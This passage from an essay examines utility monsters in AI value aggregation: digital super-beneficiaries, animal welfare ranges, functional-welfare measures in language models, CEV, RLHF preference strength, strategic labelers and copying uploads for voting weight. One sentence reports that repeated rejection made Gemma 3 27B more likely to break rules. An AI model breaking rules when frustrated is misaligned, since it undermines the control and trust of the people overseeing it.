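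More speculatively, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could have a wider hedonic range, with pleasures that no human brain can produce. They argue that if more intense feelings produce stronger responses, natural selection should have matched the intensity of each feeling to what is at stake. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future chances to reproduce. No single meal or mating has as much at stake per second, because starving takes weeks and a minute of mating produces few offspring on average. Selection would therefore have favoured pains that are more intense, second for second, than pleasures. A designer of digital minds could remove this imbalance by making pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

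This argument supports only a limited increase. If the worst human pain were 20 times as intense as the greatest human pleasure, we would have some reason to think that pleasures 20 times as strong are possible, because brains already produce feelings of that strength. We would have no reason to expect pleasures a million times as strong. The argument also assumes that more intense pleasures motivate more strongly. Williams (2026) notes in *Do bots feel bad?* that research on mammals suggests that liking something and wanting it depend on different brain networks, and that one can occur without the other.

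Felt intensity might also have a natural maximum. If a pleasure or pain takes up a mind's whole attention and overrides every other concern, a stronger one seems impossible. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a larger mind that is "more conscious" could contain a greater amount of maximally intense experience. This answer relies on size rather than intensity, and they don't explain how to measure the amount.

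*Questions about and Objections* goes further and suggests that all minds capable of conscious pleasure and pain have the same maximum, because it is otherwise hard to explain what would make one mind's pleasure more intense than another's. A commenter on the post replies that some comparisons seem possible. If two brains are identical except that one has less sensitive pain neurons, the same injury probably hurts that one less. But the commenter concedes that there may be no fact about how much less, and a machine cannot compute a sum without that number. If the maximum is the same for everyone, a wider hedonic range is impossible, though digital minds could still be cheaper, faster and more constantly happy than we are.

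### Easy preferences and superhuman achievements

On preference-satisfaction theories, a being's life goes better the more its preferences are satisfied. A designer could create a mind with only one, easily satisfied preference, such as that there be at least fourteen stars or that someone press a particular red button at least once. Such a mind might not have to be conscious, since on some accounts a system has a preference whenever attributing one helps explain its goal-directed behaviour. Some philosophers don't count unreasonable preferences, such as an obsessive wish to count every blade of grass on Princeton's lawns, and others count only preferences that the being endorses. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that these restrictions would stop a designer from making minds that are easy to satisfy, because digital minds could be given virtual versions of the love, knowledge and achievement that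 humans want, using few resources.

A being that only wants someone to press a button once doesn't threaten anyone else's share of resources. After the press, it gains nothing from further resources, so an AI that maximizes summed utility gives it no more. It becomes a utility monster only if its wants are endless as well as easy to satisfy, for instance if it wants as many button presses as possible. An AI that could create new minds might also fill the world with easily satisfied ones.

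Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for us in a way that doesn't depend entirely on how we feel about them. These typically include knowledge, friendship, achievement and moral virtue, and digital minds might have far more of each. A digital mind could start life with perfect moral motivation, whereas every human adult has done something wrong. On one account, achievements are more valuable when they involve a more elaborate hierarchy of plans, and a mind that never lost motivation could pursue ever more elaborate projects.

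Having more of a good may not make a life proportionally better, and pursuing one good to an extreme could leave little room for the others. Another view, which goes back to Aristotle, is that a being flourishes by realizing its own nature. This seems to limit how much any being can flourish, since it can't do more than fully realize its nature. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably go somewhat beyond humans even on this view, but they admit it is unclear what radically superhuman flourishing would be.

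### Mind size and moral status

A larger mind might have more welfare, but it would also cost more to build and run. Suppose welfare is proportional to $c^{\alpha}$, where $c$ is the mind's cost. If $\alpha$ is 1/2, a mind that costs 100 times as much has only 10 times the welfare, and the same money would have produced more welfare in 100 small minds. If $\alpha$ is 3/2, the large mind has 1,000 times the welfare, and a few giant minds are the best use of resources. Shulman and Bostrom leave open which is true, but argue that it would be a suspicious coincidence if the most efficient size were ours. Even if it were, our brains might not have the most efficient structure. Much of the cortex processes visual detail, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people, so a designer might save resources by leaving such parts out.

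Humans could lose out to a single utility monster, but one is likely only if a mind's welfare grows faster than the resources it needs. If welfare grows more slowly, humans could instead lose out to huge numbers of tiny minds.

Several modest advantages could also multiply into a large one. A mind might need a tenth as many resources to run, feel pleasure ten times as much of the time, and have pleasures ten times as strong. It would then get 1,000 times as much pleasure from each unit of resource.

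Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries from super-patients, which are beings with superhuman moral status. A super-patient's headache might feel exactly like a human's and still matter more. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that moral status depends on psychological capacities, and these could reach superhuman levels. Others claim that humans already have full moral status and that nothing can exceed it.

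A plain sum of utilities does not include moral status. A designer who wanted to include it could give each individual a weight $s_i$ and have the AI maximize $\sum_i s_i u_i$. A being with a weight of 100 would then receive the same share of resources as one that gained 100 times as much from every unit. Someone with ordinary feelings could become a utility monster this way, but only because the designer chose the weight.

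### Digital consciousness and a survey of experts

Shulman and Bostrom argue that because there are so many routes to super-beneficiaries, at least one is likely to work. That is a good reason not to rely too heavily on an objection to any single route. But most of the routes depend on digital consciousness. If software cannot be conscious, it cannot feel pleasure, and greater speed or cheaper hardware would not change that. Any welfare would have to come from satisfied preferences, or perhaps from achievements, and many people doubt that these can benefit a being that feels nothing. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a silicon computer could be conscious if it ran the right computations, but some biological theories of consciousness imply that it could not.

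*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people on these questions, conducted in February and March 2025. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who reported no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad recruited them partly through research groups on digital minds and warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider the subject important. The median estimate was 90% that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle, and 10% that a computer system could have welfare without subjective experience.

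Participants also estimated what share of digital minds' total welfare would belong to super-beneficiaries ten years after the creation of the first digital mind. Caviola and Saad defined super-beneficiaries as having more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human, and asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The most common answer was 0%, the median was 7.5% and the mean was 23.1%.

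Sceptics mentioned technical barriers and the lack of a commercial reason to build such minds. Some thought that extra computing power might make behaviour more sophisticated without increasing welfare proportionally, and others questioned whether having "1,000 times a human's" capacity for welfare means anything. Participants on the other side cited fast hardware, the possibility that humans are already super-beneficiaries compared with insects, and utilitarians who might create such minds on purpose.

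These answers are about the first decade, so they are weak evidence about whether super-beneficiaries could ever exist. A low percentage may also reflect a small chance of a very large effect. One argument in the responses was that super-beneficiaries would account for either almost none of the total or nearly all of it, so someone who accepts that and answers 7.5% may mean that there is roughly a 7.5% chance of the latter.

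### Welfare ranges in animals

Animals offer some evidence of how much capacity for welfare varies between kinds of mind. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, estimated the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species relative to humans, where an individual's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can be in at a given time. Capacity for welfare over a lifetime also depends on lifespan. An animal with half a human's range that lives for 10 years would have one-sixteenth the capacity of a human who lives for 80.

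Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's feelings directly. The researchers therefore searched the scientific literature for more than 100 traits that might be related to it, such as parental care and the ability to stop a response that used to bring a reward. They used several models to turn these traits into welfare ranges, and ran simulations with many random draws to estimate the uncertainty. Finally, they adjusted the results for the chance that each species is sentient and for possible differences in how fast animals experience time. Some of their estimates, with humans at 1, are:

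| Species | Median estimate | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

Rethink Priorities calls these numbers placeholders. Its researchers assumed hedonism when they calculated them, and think that rejecting it might reduce them by about two-thirds. *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* recommends very low confidence in the numbers, partly because the simple additive model behind most of them depends on a literature with large gaps. Rethink Priorities's researchers are more confident about broad comparisons. They think that if hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, there is a 65% chance that humans and the vertebrates they studied have welfare ranges within a factor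 of ten of one another.

If that is right, Russell's claim that humans are utility monsters relative to rats is doubtful, at least as a claim about how intensely we feel. It also counts against the idea that welfare rises steeply with brain size. But it is weak evidence about minds that people design. Evolution did not select animals for their welfare, so similar ranges may only mean that similar pressures produced similar feelings. A welfare range also leaves out lifespan, so it excludes any advantage a digital mind gets from living more subjective years.

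### Measuring welfare in language models

Researchers have also begun to measure something like welfare in AI systems. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) combined models' verbal reports with tests of what they chose to do. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) covered 56 models. The researchers gave a model two conversation transcripts, formatted as if it had taken part in both, asked which had made it happier, and fitted a utility function to its answers. They also asked it to rate how happy each conversation had made it from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47, and they agreed more closely in more capable models. The researchers also estimated a zero point between good and bad experiences, and found that models tried to end bad ones when they could. They call the result functional wellbeing and do not claim that the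 models are conscious.

These numbers can't be used to compare a model's welfare with a human's, because the fitted scale, like Alice's, has no fixed unit. A zero point separates good experiences from bad ones but doesn't set the size of the unit. Even if larger models give more consistent answers, they don't necessarily have a greater capacity for welfare.

Williams questions whether such studies have found pleasure and pain, even in a sense that doesn't require consciousness. The results might instead reflect preferences, judgments about what is valuable, or a model's tracking of the feelings of a character it is playing. Williams accepts that the internal states researchers have found vary by degree. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers raised the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking from safe to dangerous. As the dose rose, the model's internal activity shifted along an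 axis that correlates with how pleasant or unpleasant people rate different emotions. But the experiment only compares states within one model.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) proposes three tests for attributing a state such as frustration to a model. Several measures of the state should agree, and it should predict behaviour outside the situation that produced it. If researchers fine-tune the model to change the state, the new version should also still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation history. In the paper's experiments, repeatedly rejecting the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B increased its signs of frustration and made it more likely to break rules. Even if a state passed all three tests, they would not show how to weigh the model's frustration against a person's pain, so whether an AI treated Gemma as a utility monster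 would depend on the weights its designers chose.

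## People with unusually intense or unbounded preferences

A utility monster could also be an ordinary person who wants something very badly. Suppose a town is deciding whether to install streetlights. Carol, an amateur astronomer who has watched the sky for forty years, wants the nights to stay dark, and an AI gives her preference a weight of 10,000. A thousand other residents want the lights, and the AI gives each of their preferences a weight of 5. The lights would add 5,000 to the sum and subtract 10,000, so the town stays dark. At 5 each, it would take more than 2,000 residents to outweigh Carol.

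Carol has no superhuman capacity for pleasure. The numbers represent preferences, not welfare, so she may not even be happier in a dark town than her neighbours would be in a lit one. The outcome depends on the figure of 10,000 that the AI entered for her preference, and she would have lost if it had entered 4,900.

### What could justify the 10,000

Carol's choices can show what she would give up for dark skies. Suppose the AI counts anyone's death as a loss of 20,000. If Carol's stake is 10,000, she should accept up to a one-in-three risk of dying to keep the town dark, because a two-thirds chance of gaining 10,000 balances a one-third chance of losing 20,000. Her neighbours should accept a risk of about 1 in 4,000 to get the lights. If Carol refuses even a 1-in-100 risk, her stake is at most about 200, and the AI chooses the lights.

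But choices only reveal ratios, since a utility function has no fixed scale. If Carol accepts the one-in-three risk, she may care enormously about the stars, or she may care very little about staying alive. The AI gets 10,000 only by assuming that death is equally bad for everyone, and none of her choices can confirm that. People also choose badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and that the wording of a question sways them. An AI can try to learn people's errors along with their preferences, but the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two, including the absurd one in which people try to frustrate their own wishes.

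Willingness to pay measures the strength of a preference in dollars. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, recommend it for training language models because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a rating of 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a rating of 1. They assume that every dollar is worth the same to the person paying, which doesn't hold between rich and poor people. With logarithmic utility, a dollar adds 100 times as much utility for someone who has $10,000 as for someone who has $1 million. If Carol has $1 million and offers $10,000 for dark skies, and a neighbour with savings of $10,000 offers $100 for streetlights, their stakes are about equal. Someone who cares a great deal but has no money can't offer anything.

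Asking people to rate how much they care avoids the bias toward wealth, but one person's 9 out of 10 may be another's 6. A ten-point scale also can't express a stake 2,000 times as large as someone else's. If the AI instead lets people name any number, they can exaggerate enough to get the outcome they want.

Emotion is evidence that something matters to a person, but it is a poor measure of how much. Carol may weep at the town meeting and then refuse to spend a weekend collecting signatures, while a calmer neighbour spends years campaigning for the lights. Brain data has a similar problem. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* considers someone choosing pizza who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. An AI could break this circle by using neurotransmitter measurements to work out which slice the person would enjoy most. But Arbital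 also mentions a vegetarian who would enjoy pepperoni most and still doesn't want it, so measuring enjoyment can miss what someone prefers.

Even a complete readout of Carol's brain would consist of physical quantities, and somebody would have to decide how to convert them into units of preference. Russell's argument from similar brains allows that Carol might care twice or ten times as much as her neighbours, but hardly 2,000 times. Together, this evidence might convince us that nobody in town cares more than Carol. It would probably not show whether her stake is above or below 5,000, which the AI has to determine.

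### How CEV counts strength

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also lets the strong wishes of a few people outweigh the weak wishes of many. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. A preference is muddled if it contradicts itself, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. In a plain sum, the 10% would win if they had, on average, more than six times as much at stake as the 60%. CEV has no such formula, and Yudkowsky says only that coherence grows as more people agree and as they support their wishes with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy".

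Counting the strength of preferences protects things that a minority cares about deeply and the majority barely cares about. In Arbital's example, once a superintelligence can provide for everyone, most people would gain little from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly opposes it should be able to prevent it. Animal-rights activists would then not need to seize control of the AI. Carol benefits too, especially since she only wants to block a change, which CEV makes easier than bringing one about.

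These protections are tentative. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky reclassifies the rules about coherence and influence as features that might suit a good world to live in, but that the first version of the AI might leave out. He worries that they could make the programmers' initial design too hard to replace.

Fanatics also have strong emotions and a settled philosophy. Some would lose their hatred under extrapolation, because it rests on factual mistakes or because they would be ashamed of it if they understood it. But a fanatic whose wishes survive extrapolation keeps the extra weight.

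A later version of CEV settles disagreements in a simulated parliament, an idea Bostrom had proposed for people torn between moral theories. Each person has a delegate with limited influence, who can spend most of it on whatever that person cares about most. The delegates negotiate as if the AI would pick one vote at random and carry it out, although it never does. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, for whom heaven is worth 1 and hell −100. If negotiations fail, the other 99% face a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell, which has an expected value of −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% the entire future in return for not being hurt, which is worth 0.

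The 1% have this power because hell is worse than heaven is good. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, the expected value without a deal would be 0.98, and the 1% could demand very little.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) describes an even smaller group, who believe that heretics deserve torture. Their delegates will vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise unless the heretics' delegates agree to vote for a lesser one. If the fanatics are one in a million and the worst punishment is ten million times as bad as the lesser one, then a one-in-a-million chance of the worst is ten times as bad as the certainty of the lesser. The heretics' delegates therefore vote to have their own people punished. The lesser punishment can also be horrific, if the AI can devise something far worse.

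These fanatics would find it harder to prevail under a plain sum. If 1% of people want to put the other 99% through a hell worth −100 to each of them, each fanatic needs a stake of more than 9,900 to outweigh the victims. Cederborg proposes ignoring any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting it. This would exclude preferences for hurting others, but not Carol's preference, which is about streetlights.

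### Preferences without a limit

Carol's stake is finite, so a big enough town can outweigh her. That may not be true of someone whose preferences are unbounded, meaning that for any number, some possible outcome is worth more than that number to them. Suppose Dan wants to live as long as possible and gets 1 unit of utility from every further year, no matter how many he has already had. An AI could then reason its way to almost any sacrifice:

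1. An action would cost other people a total of $L$ and has some probability $p$, above zero, of winning Dan a prize.
2. Since Dan's utility has no limit, some prize is worth more than $L/p$ to him.
3. The expected gain from that prize is more than $p \times L/p$, which is $L$.
4. The action therefore raises the expected sum, and the AI takes it.

If an action takes 100 units of welfare from each of eight billion people and has a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, it still increases expected total welfare when success would yield more than $8 \times 10^{23}$ years worth one unit each.

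The argument uses only finite numbers, but it assumes that the probability stays the same as the prize grows. If each doubling of the prize makes it a third as likely, the expected gain shrinks by a third each time, and the AI can ignore Dan's wilder hopes. If the probability falls more slowly than the prize grows, the expected gain grows with the prize. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising larger and larger rewards.

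With the right series of prizes, Dan's expected utility becomes infinite. In the St Petersburg gamble, a puzzle from the eighteenth century, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss $n$, which has a probability of $1/2^n$, Dan gets a prize worth $2^n$ to him. Each possible toss adds 1 to his expected utility:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\cdot 2^n = 1+1+1+\cdots=\infty$$

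Anyone with unbounded utility can face such a gamble, even if their utility grows very slowly. A being with logarithmic utility would need prizes of about 8.9 million units of resource on the fourth toss and 79 trillion on the fifth. Such a being got only half the resources when the AI was dividing a fixed stock, but no fixed stock limits the prizes here.

If the game stops after 1,000 tosses, it is worth only 1,000 to Dan, less than the 5,000 that Carol's neighbours stood to gain. The infinite expected value comes entirely from prizes that are astronomically large and unlikely. The same problem arises without a coin if the AI is unsure how long Dan could live or how large the universe is, and its probabilities for ever larger amounts of welfare fall no faster than those in the game.

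If Dan's expected utility is infinite and everyone else's is finite, the sum is infinite whether the AI feeds the others or starves them, so the AI has no reason to feed them. A one-in-a-billion chance of playing the game also has infinite expected utility for Dan, so the AI has no reason to prefer letting him play for certain. If Eve hates every outcome exactly as much as Dan likes it, her expected utility is minus infinity, and the sum is undefined. Dan alone can make the sum undefined if he wins a prize when the first heads comes on an odd toss and loses as much as he would have won when it comes on an even one. His expected utility is then the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., which does not converge.

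The closest human case is someone who thinks that salvation or damnation is at stake. Suppose a believer is convinced that closing the town's theatre would save souls, and that one soul outweighs any amount of worldly happiness. If the AI gives this infinite weight, it closes the theatre no matter how many people object, even for the slightest chance of saving anyone. If another believer is equally convinced that the theatre must stay open, the sum is undefined. Russell's upper bound on the weight of a religious belief would prevent both results.

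An AI would have reason to doubt that the stake is infinite. Someone who valued salvation infinitely would give up everything else for the smallest improvement in the odds, but most devout people also spend time on work and holidays. Such a person would also violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which requires that a small enough risk of the worst outcome be worth taking for something better. And an AI that corrects factual mistakes, as CEV would, might conclude that the theatre has no effect on anyone's soul. But these doubts don't solve the problem, because if the AI thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the stake is infinite, the stake's expected value is still infinite.

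### Exaggeration and cultivated desires

An AI that asks people how much they care gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the last free plot in a community garden, which is worth 6 to Ann and 4 to Ben. If both tell the truth, Ann gets the plot and the total is 6. But Ben can win by reporting 7, Ann can respond with 8, and so on. If the scale stops at 100, both end up reporting 100 and the AI tosses a coin, which lowers the expected total to 5. Neither has a reason to go back to telling the truth, because a truthful report would lose to the other's 100.

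Payments can remove the incentive to lie. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays an amount equal to the loss their participation causes the others. Ann would pay 4 for the plot, because that is what Ben loses. Ben would have to pay 6 to win it from her, though it is worth only 4 to him. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies this idea to dividing resources when people express preferences instead of giving exact numbers. But the payments make money the unit of measurement again, which favours the rich.

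An AI that could read minds would not need reports or payments. Yudkowsky imagines that CEV might work from a complete readout of each person's brain. If Ben claimed that the plot was worth 100 to him, the AI would see that it was worth 4.

Even if the AI can read Ben's mind, Ben can still change how much he wants the plot. He could spend a year picturing the garden, surround himself with people who talk of nothing else, or take a drug that makes him obsessive. A mind that runs as software might only have to edit a setting. If Ben's stake rises to 9, the AI reads it correctly and gives him the plot, because that now produces the largest sum. Ann can do the same, and the result may be worse than if both had only exaggerated. If both raise their actual stakes to 100, the loser misses out on something worth 100 to them, instead of the 4 or 6 it would have been worth if they had only claimed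 to want it that much.

CEV leaves out desires that people would not want it to count, but Ben wanted to have this one, and after a year he may well have a settled philosophy that supports it. An AI could instead announce that it will ignore any desire people cultivate to influence it. The announcement might raise the total by discouraging people from cultivating such desires. But once Ben has the desire, satisfying it adds most to the sum, so an AI that recalculates at every step would satisfy it despite the announcement.

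Such a rule would also have to separate the desires people cultivate from those they simply have. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a related problem in *What Is Equality?* (1981), where a man named Louis deliberately acquires expensive tastes. Dworkin was arguing against equal welfare for everyone, which would require giving Louis extra resources to make up for his new tastes. He thought it fairer to give people equal resources and let them satisfy their tastes from their own shares.

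If Louis now needs four times as much as anyone else for the same welfare, equal welfare would require giving him four times an ordinary share. An AI that maximizes summed utility would instead give him a quarter of an ordinary share if utility is square-root, an equal share if it is logarithmic, and twice an ordinary share if it is $-1/x$. Expensive tastes therefore increase his share only in some cases. Ben's method is more reliable because it raises what he gains from the same plot. Dworkin's complaint still applies to Ben, who gets the plot instead of Ann because of a desire he chose to have.

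### How training for language models treats strength

Developers of language models mostly collect data that doesn't record how strong a preference is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers compare two responses and pick the better one, and the developer trains the model to produce responses like the ones they pick. Each choice records which response a labeler prefers but not by how much. If the residents of Carol's town were the labelers, she would lose by a thousand to one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that pooling many labelers' choices amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its rank on each ballot.

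Recording only which response people prefer, and not how strongly, limits the influence of utility monsters, but it also discards information that a developer may need. Whitfill and Slocum compare a model that fixes a dangerous medical error, for a gain of 100, with one that slightly improves two other answers, for gains of 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model from such choices alone. Developers usually estimate the strength of a preference from how reliably people choose one response over another, but people reject a spelling mistake almost as reliably as they reject dangerous medical advice.

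Whitfill and Slocum measured the strength of preferences directly by having five labelers state how much they would pay for the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs. The labelers said this took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. However, nobody paid, and the labelers had no stake in the outcome. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each labeler's amounts by how widely those amounts varied. This rescaling would hide a labeler who felt everything 100 times as strongly. It suits their purpose of estimating a single developer's preferences, but using it in an AI that sums over people would need a separate justification.

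*Distortion of AI Alignment* calculates how much average utility a developer can lose by relying on choices. Here $\beta$ again measures how reliably people pick the better option. At $\beta = 5$, users pick a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 99.3% of the time. If each user makes only one comparison, then in the worst case every training method falls short of the best possible average utility by a factor of at least

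$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$. RLHF can do far worse when the developer also requires the model to stay close to its starting version. A 2026 follow-up listed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) has the friendlier subtitle *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. The worst case would be worse still with a utility monster among the users, but the 2025 analysis rules that out by assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1.

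Labelers can also lie about their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this using a mathematical model, without human participants. Each labeler in the model makes many comparisons and gives each feature of a response some weight. The training method estimates these weights and picks the policy with the highest average utility.

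In one example, two labelers choose between responses A and B. A gives each of them a utility of 1/2, while B gives the first labeler 3/4 and the second nothing. With honest feedback, A wins by 1 to 3/4. But the first labeler can pretend to dislike the feature of A that the second one likes. A then appears to be worth 0 to the first labeler, so its total drops to 1/2 and B wins. The first labeler gets this result by inventing an aversion to what the other person enjoys, without exaggerating any real desire.

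Another of their examples contains a fake utility monster. Of 1,001 labelers, a thousand mildly prefer one response. The last gains almost nothing from the alternative but answers as if they cared about one of its features a thousand times as much as any of the others care about theirs. That stated preference narrowly outweighs the other thousand combined, so the trained model gives everyone almost no benefit.

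A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with $k$ labelers, any such method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average utility. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must always follow one particular voter, only ever choose between the same two options, or pick at random among rules of these two kinds.

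They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. For each feature, it uses the median of the labelers' estimated preferences instead of the average, and it allows for uncertainty in the estimates. If the developer can adjust every feature independently, the gain from lying shrinks as each labeler makes more comparisons. In Carol's town, the median resident has a stake of 5 in favour of the lights whether Carol claims 10,000 or 10 million. But if her stake really is 10,000, that doesn't change the median either. The proof that the median comes close to the average assumes that extreme preferences are very rare, so it does not cover a population that contains a true utility monster.

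Some surveys treat strategic feedback as an open problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that the way a developer collects feedback determines which preferences the developer can observe. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests voting rules that are harder to manipulate than a Borda count, models that represent disagreement instead of averaging it away, and feedback that contains more information than a simple choice. Richer feedback could reveal that Carol cares more than her neighbours, but it also makes exaggeration easier if labelers can state amounts they never have to pay.

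## Making copies to gain weight in the sum

If the AI gave Carol's wish for dark skies the same weight of 5 as each of her thousand neighbours' wishes, she could still outweigh them by becoming 1,001 people. No human can do that, but an upload, a software copy of a person's mind, might need only enough disk space to do it.

Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), a short story posted on LessWrong, is about a man who tries to gain influence over an AI by copying himself. In 2045, the Singularity Institute is a week away from starting an AI that will carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Dr. Evil has lost the race to build his own AI. He can scan brains and run them as software, but too slowly to compete. He remembers that CEV is supposed to weigh all humans equally, and reasons that an uploaded human surely counts as human. If he makes a trillion copies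 of himself, the rest of humanity will hold less than 1% of the weight.

He has room for only a few hundred uploads, so he compresses them. A trillion identical files, compressed together, take up little more space than one. The AI might treat identical copies as a single person, so he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies are still nearly identical, so the archive fits.

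With eight billion other people in the world, their share of the weight is

$$\frac{8\times10^{9}}{10^{12}+8\times10^{9}}\approx 0.8\%.$$

Compression makes the plan possible, since 300 uncompressed uploads would have given him about 0.000004%. Telling a trillion copies apart takes about 40 bits per copy, or 5 terabytes in all. He could use even less storage if copy number $n$ remembers seeing the number $n$, because the archive would then need only one upload and a short program that inserts the numbers. It would then be hard to say whether the disk holds a trillion people or one person and instructions for making more.

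In a plain sum, a small minority can win if it has more at stake. There are 125 copies for every other person, so humanity would win any question that mattered more than 125 times as much to each person as to each copy. But Dr. Evil cares a great deal about who controls the future. One commenter objected that CEV looks for coherence and doesn't average everyone's utility, so the AI might learn its principles from a few brains, which would make the number of copies matter less. But in Yudkowsky's account, coherence grows as more people agree, so copies would still help Dr. Evil wherever people disagree.

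### Having a say and having welfare

Dr. Evil's plan concerns whose preferences steer the AI, which is a separate question from whose welfare the AI should promote. An idle copy may have a claim to influence the AI but no claim to have its welfare promoted. The AI could read a stored mind's preferences from the file, much as CEV might read a living person's from their brain. But a mind stored on a disk isn't enjoying or suffering anything, so it has no welfare unless satisfying a preference can benefit a mind that isn't running.

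A stored copy feels nothing, like a patient under anaesthetic, but the patient will wake up, while the copy will wake only if the AI decides to run it. An AI that maximizes total welfare would compare running Dr. Evil with running any other mind on the same hardware, and choose whichever would add the most welfare, so he gains nothing by filling a disk with copies. Copies that are already running do have welfare, and deleting them would deprive them of their futures.

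In a comment on the story, the blogger Scott Alexander called the problem a bug in the universe, not in CEV. He argued that once most conscious beings are copies of Dr. Evil, Dr. Evil is a utility monster and it really is important to give him what he wants. This argument may hold for a trillion running copies, but it doesn't apply to the compressed archive.

Young children are in the opposite position, since they can't vote but their welfare counts. An AI could likewise use different rules to decide who gets a vote and whose welfare counts, and several of the proposed remedies work for only one of these decisions.

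### Why copying pays

Suppose $n$ people each have a weight of 1, and one of them makes $k$ copies with the same preferences. Their combined share is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+k},$$

which rises with every copy. Giving newcomers a small fixed weight only raises the number needed. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a knowledge base run by AI agents, in which every new identity starts at a minimum weight and has to earn more. But creating an identity costs almost nothing, so one operator can make enough of them to outweigh the established agents. If each copy counted for a millionth of a person, Dr. Evil would need eight quadrillion copies to get half the total weight. The incentive disappears only if each copy's weight shrinks as the copies multiply.

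Others could copy themselves in response. If everyone did so at the same rate, their shares of the sum would return to where they started and everyone would have wasted storage. But some people own far more hardware than others, so influence would depend on who owns the most.

Shulman and Bostrom explain why running copies could multiply quickly too. Software reproduces exactly, and manufacturers can keep building hardware for it as long as the new minds' work covers the cost. One mind becomes eight billion in about 33 doublings. At one doubling a month, that takes less than three years, whereas a human population growing by 1% a year would need about 2,300. Someone might also make copies for reasons other than gaining weight in the sum. A commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* imagined a scientist who splits into trillions of copies to test hypotheses and merges them once one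 finds the answer. If the AI started before the copies merged, the scientist would have nearly all the votes.

Diminishing returns also don't stop copies from taking resources. A single efficient being's share depends on how quickly returns diminish, but if $k$ running copies benefit from resources exactly as $n$ people do, the copies get $k/(n+k)$ of the stock at any rate of diminishing returns. For example, if 100 people share 1,000 units and each needs 1 to live, adding 900 copies leaves everyone with just the 1 unit they need.

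Shulman and Bostrom apply this to a basic income. If fast-growing populations of digital minds have the same right to it as humans, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people who need more, and could pay humans more than digital minds for the same reason. An AI that maximizes the sum would not give humans more because of their greater needs, since it takes more resources to produce the same welfare in a human than in a digital mind.

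### One being outweighing us, or many together

The same post objects that Shulman and Bostrom list fast reproduction as one way to create super-beneficiaries, even though they define a super-beneficiary as an individual. A trillion ordinary minds include no such individual. Their number increases the group's total welfare but doesn't make the group more efficient than humans. The post acknowledges that the passage may be in the wrong section.

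The utility monster objection is more or less convincing depending on whether the monster is one being or many copies. Parfit doubted that anyone could imagine a life millions of times as good as ours, but as Shulman and Bostrom note, he saw no such difficulty in imagining millions of lives. Copying therefore avoids his main doubt about the monster. It also weakens Nozick's complaint, because many people who would refuse to sacrifice everyone to one ecstatic being accept that the needs of a large group can outweigh those of a small one.

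By Ponthiere's definition, the copies aren't even a collective monster, because each human still receives a full equal share, although there are now more shares. A human who objects to the result has to object either to how the extra claimants came to exist or to counting each one as a separate individual.

### Whether an identical copy adds anything

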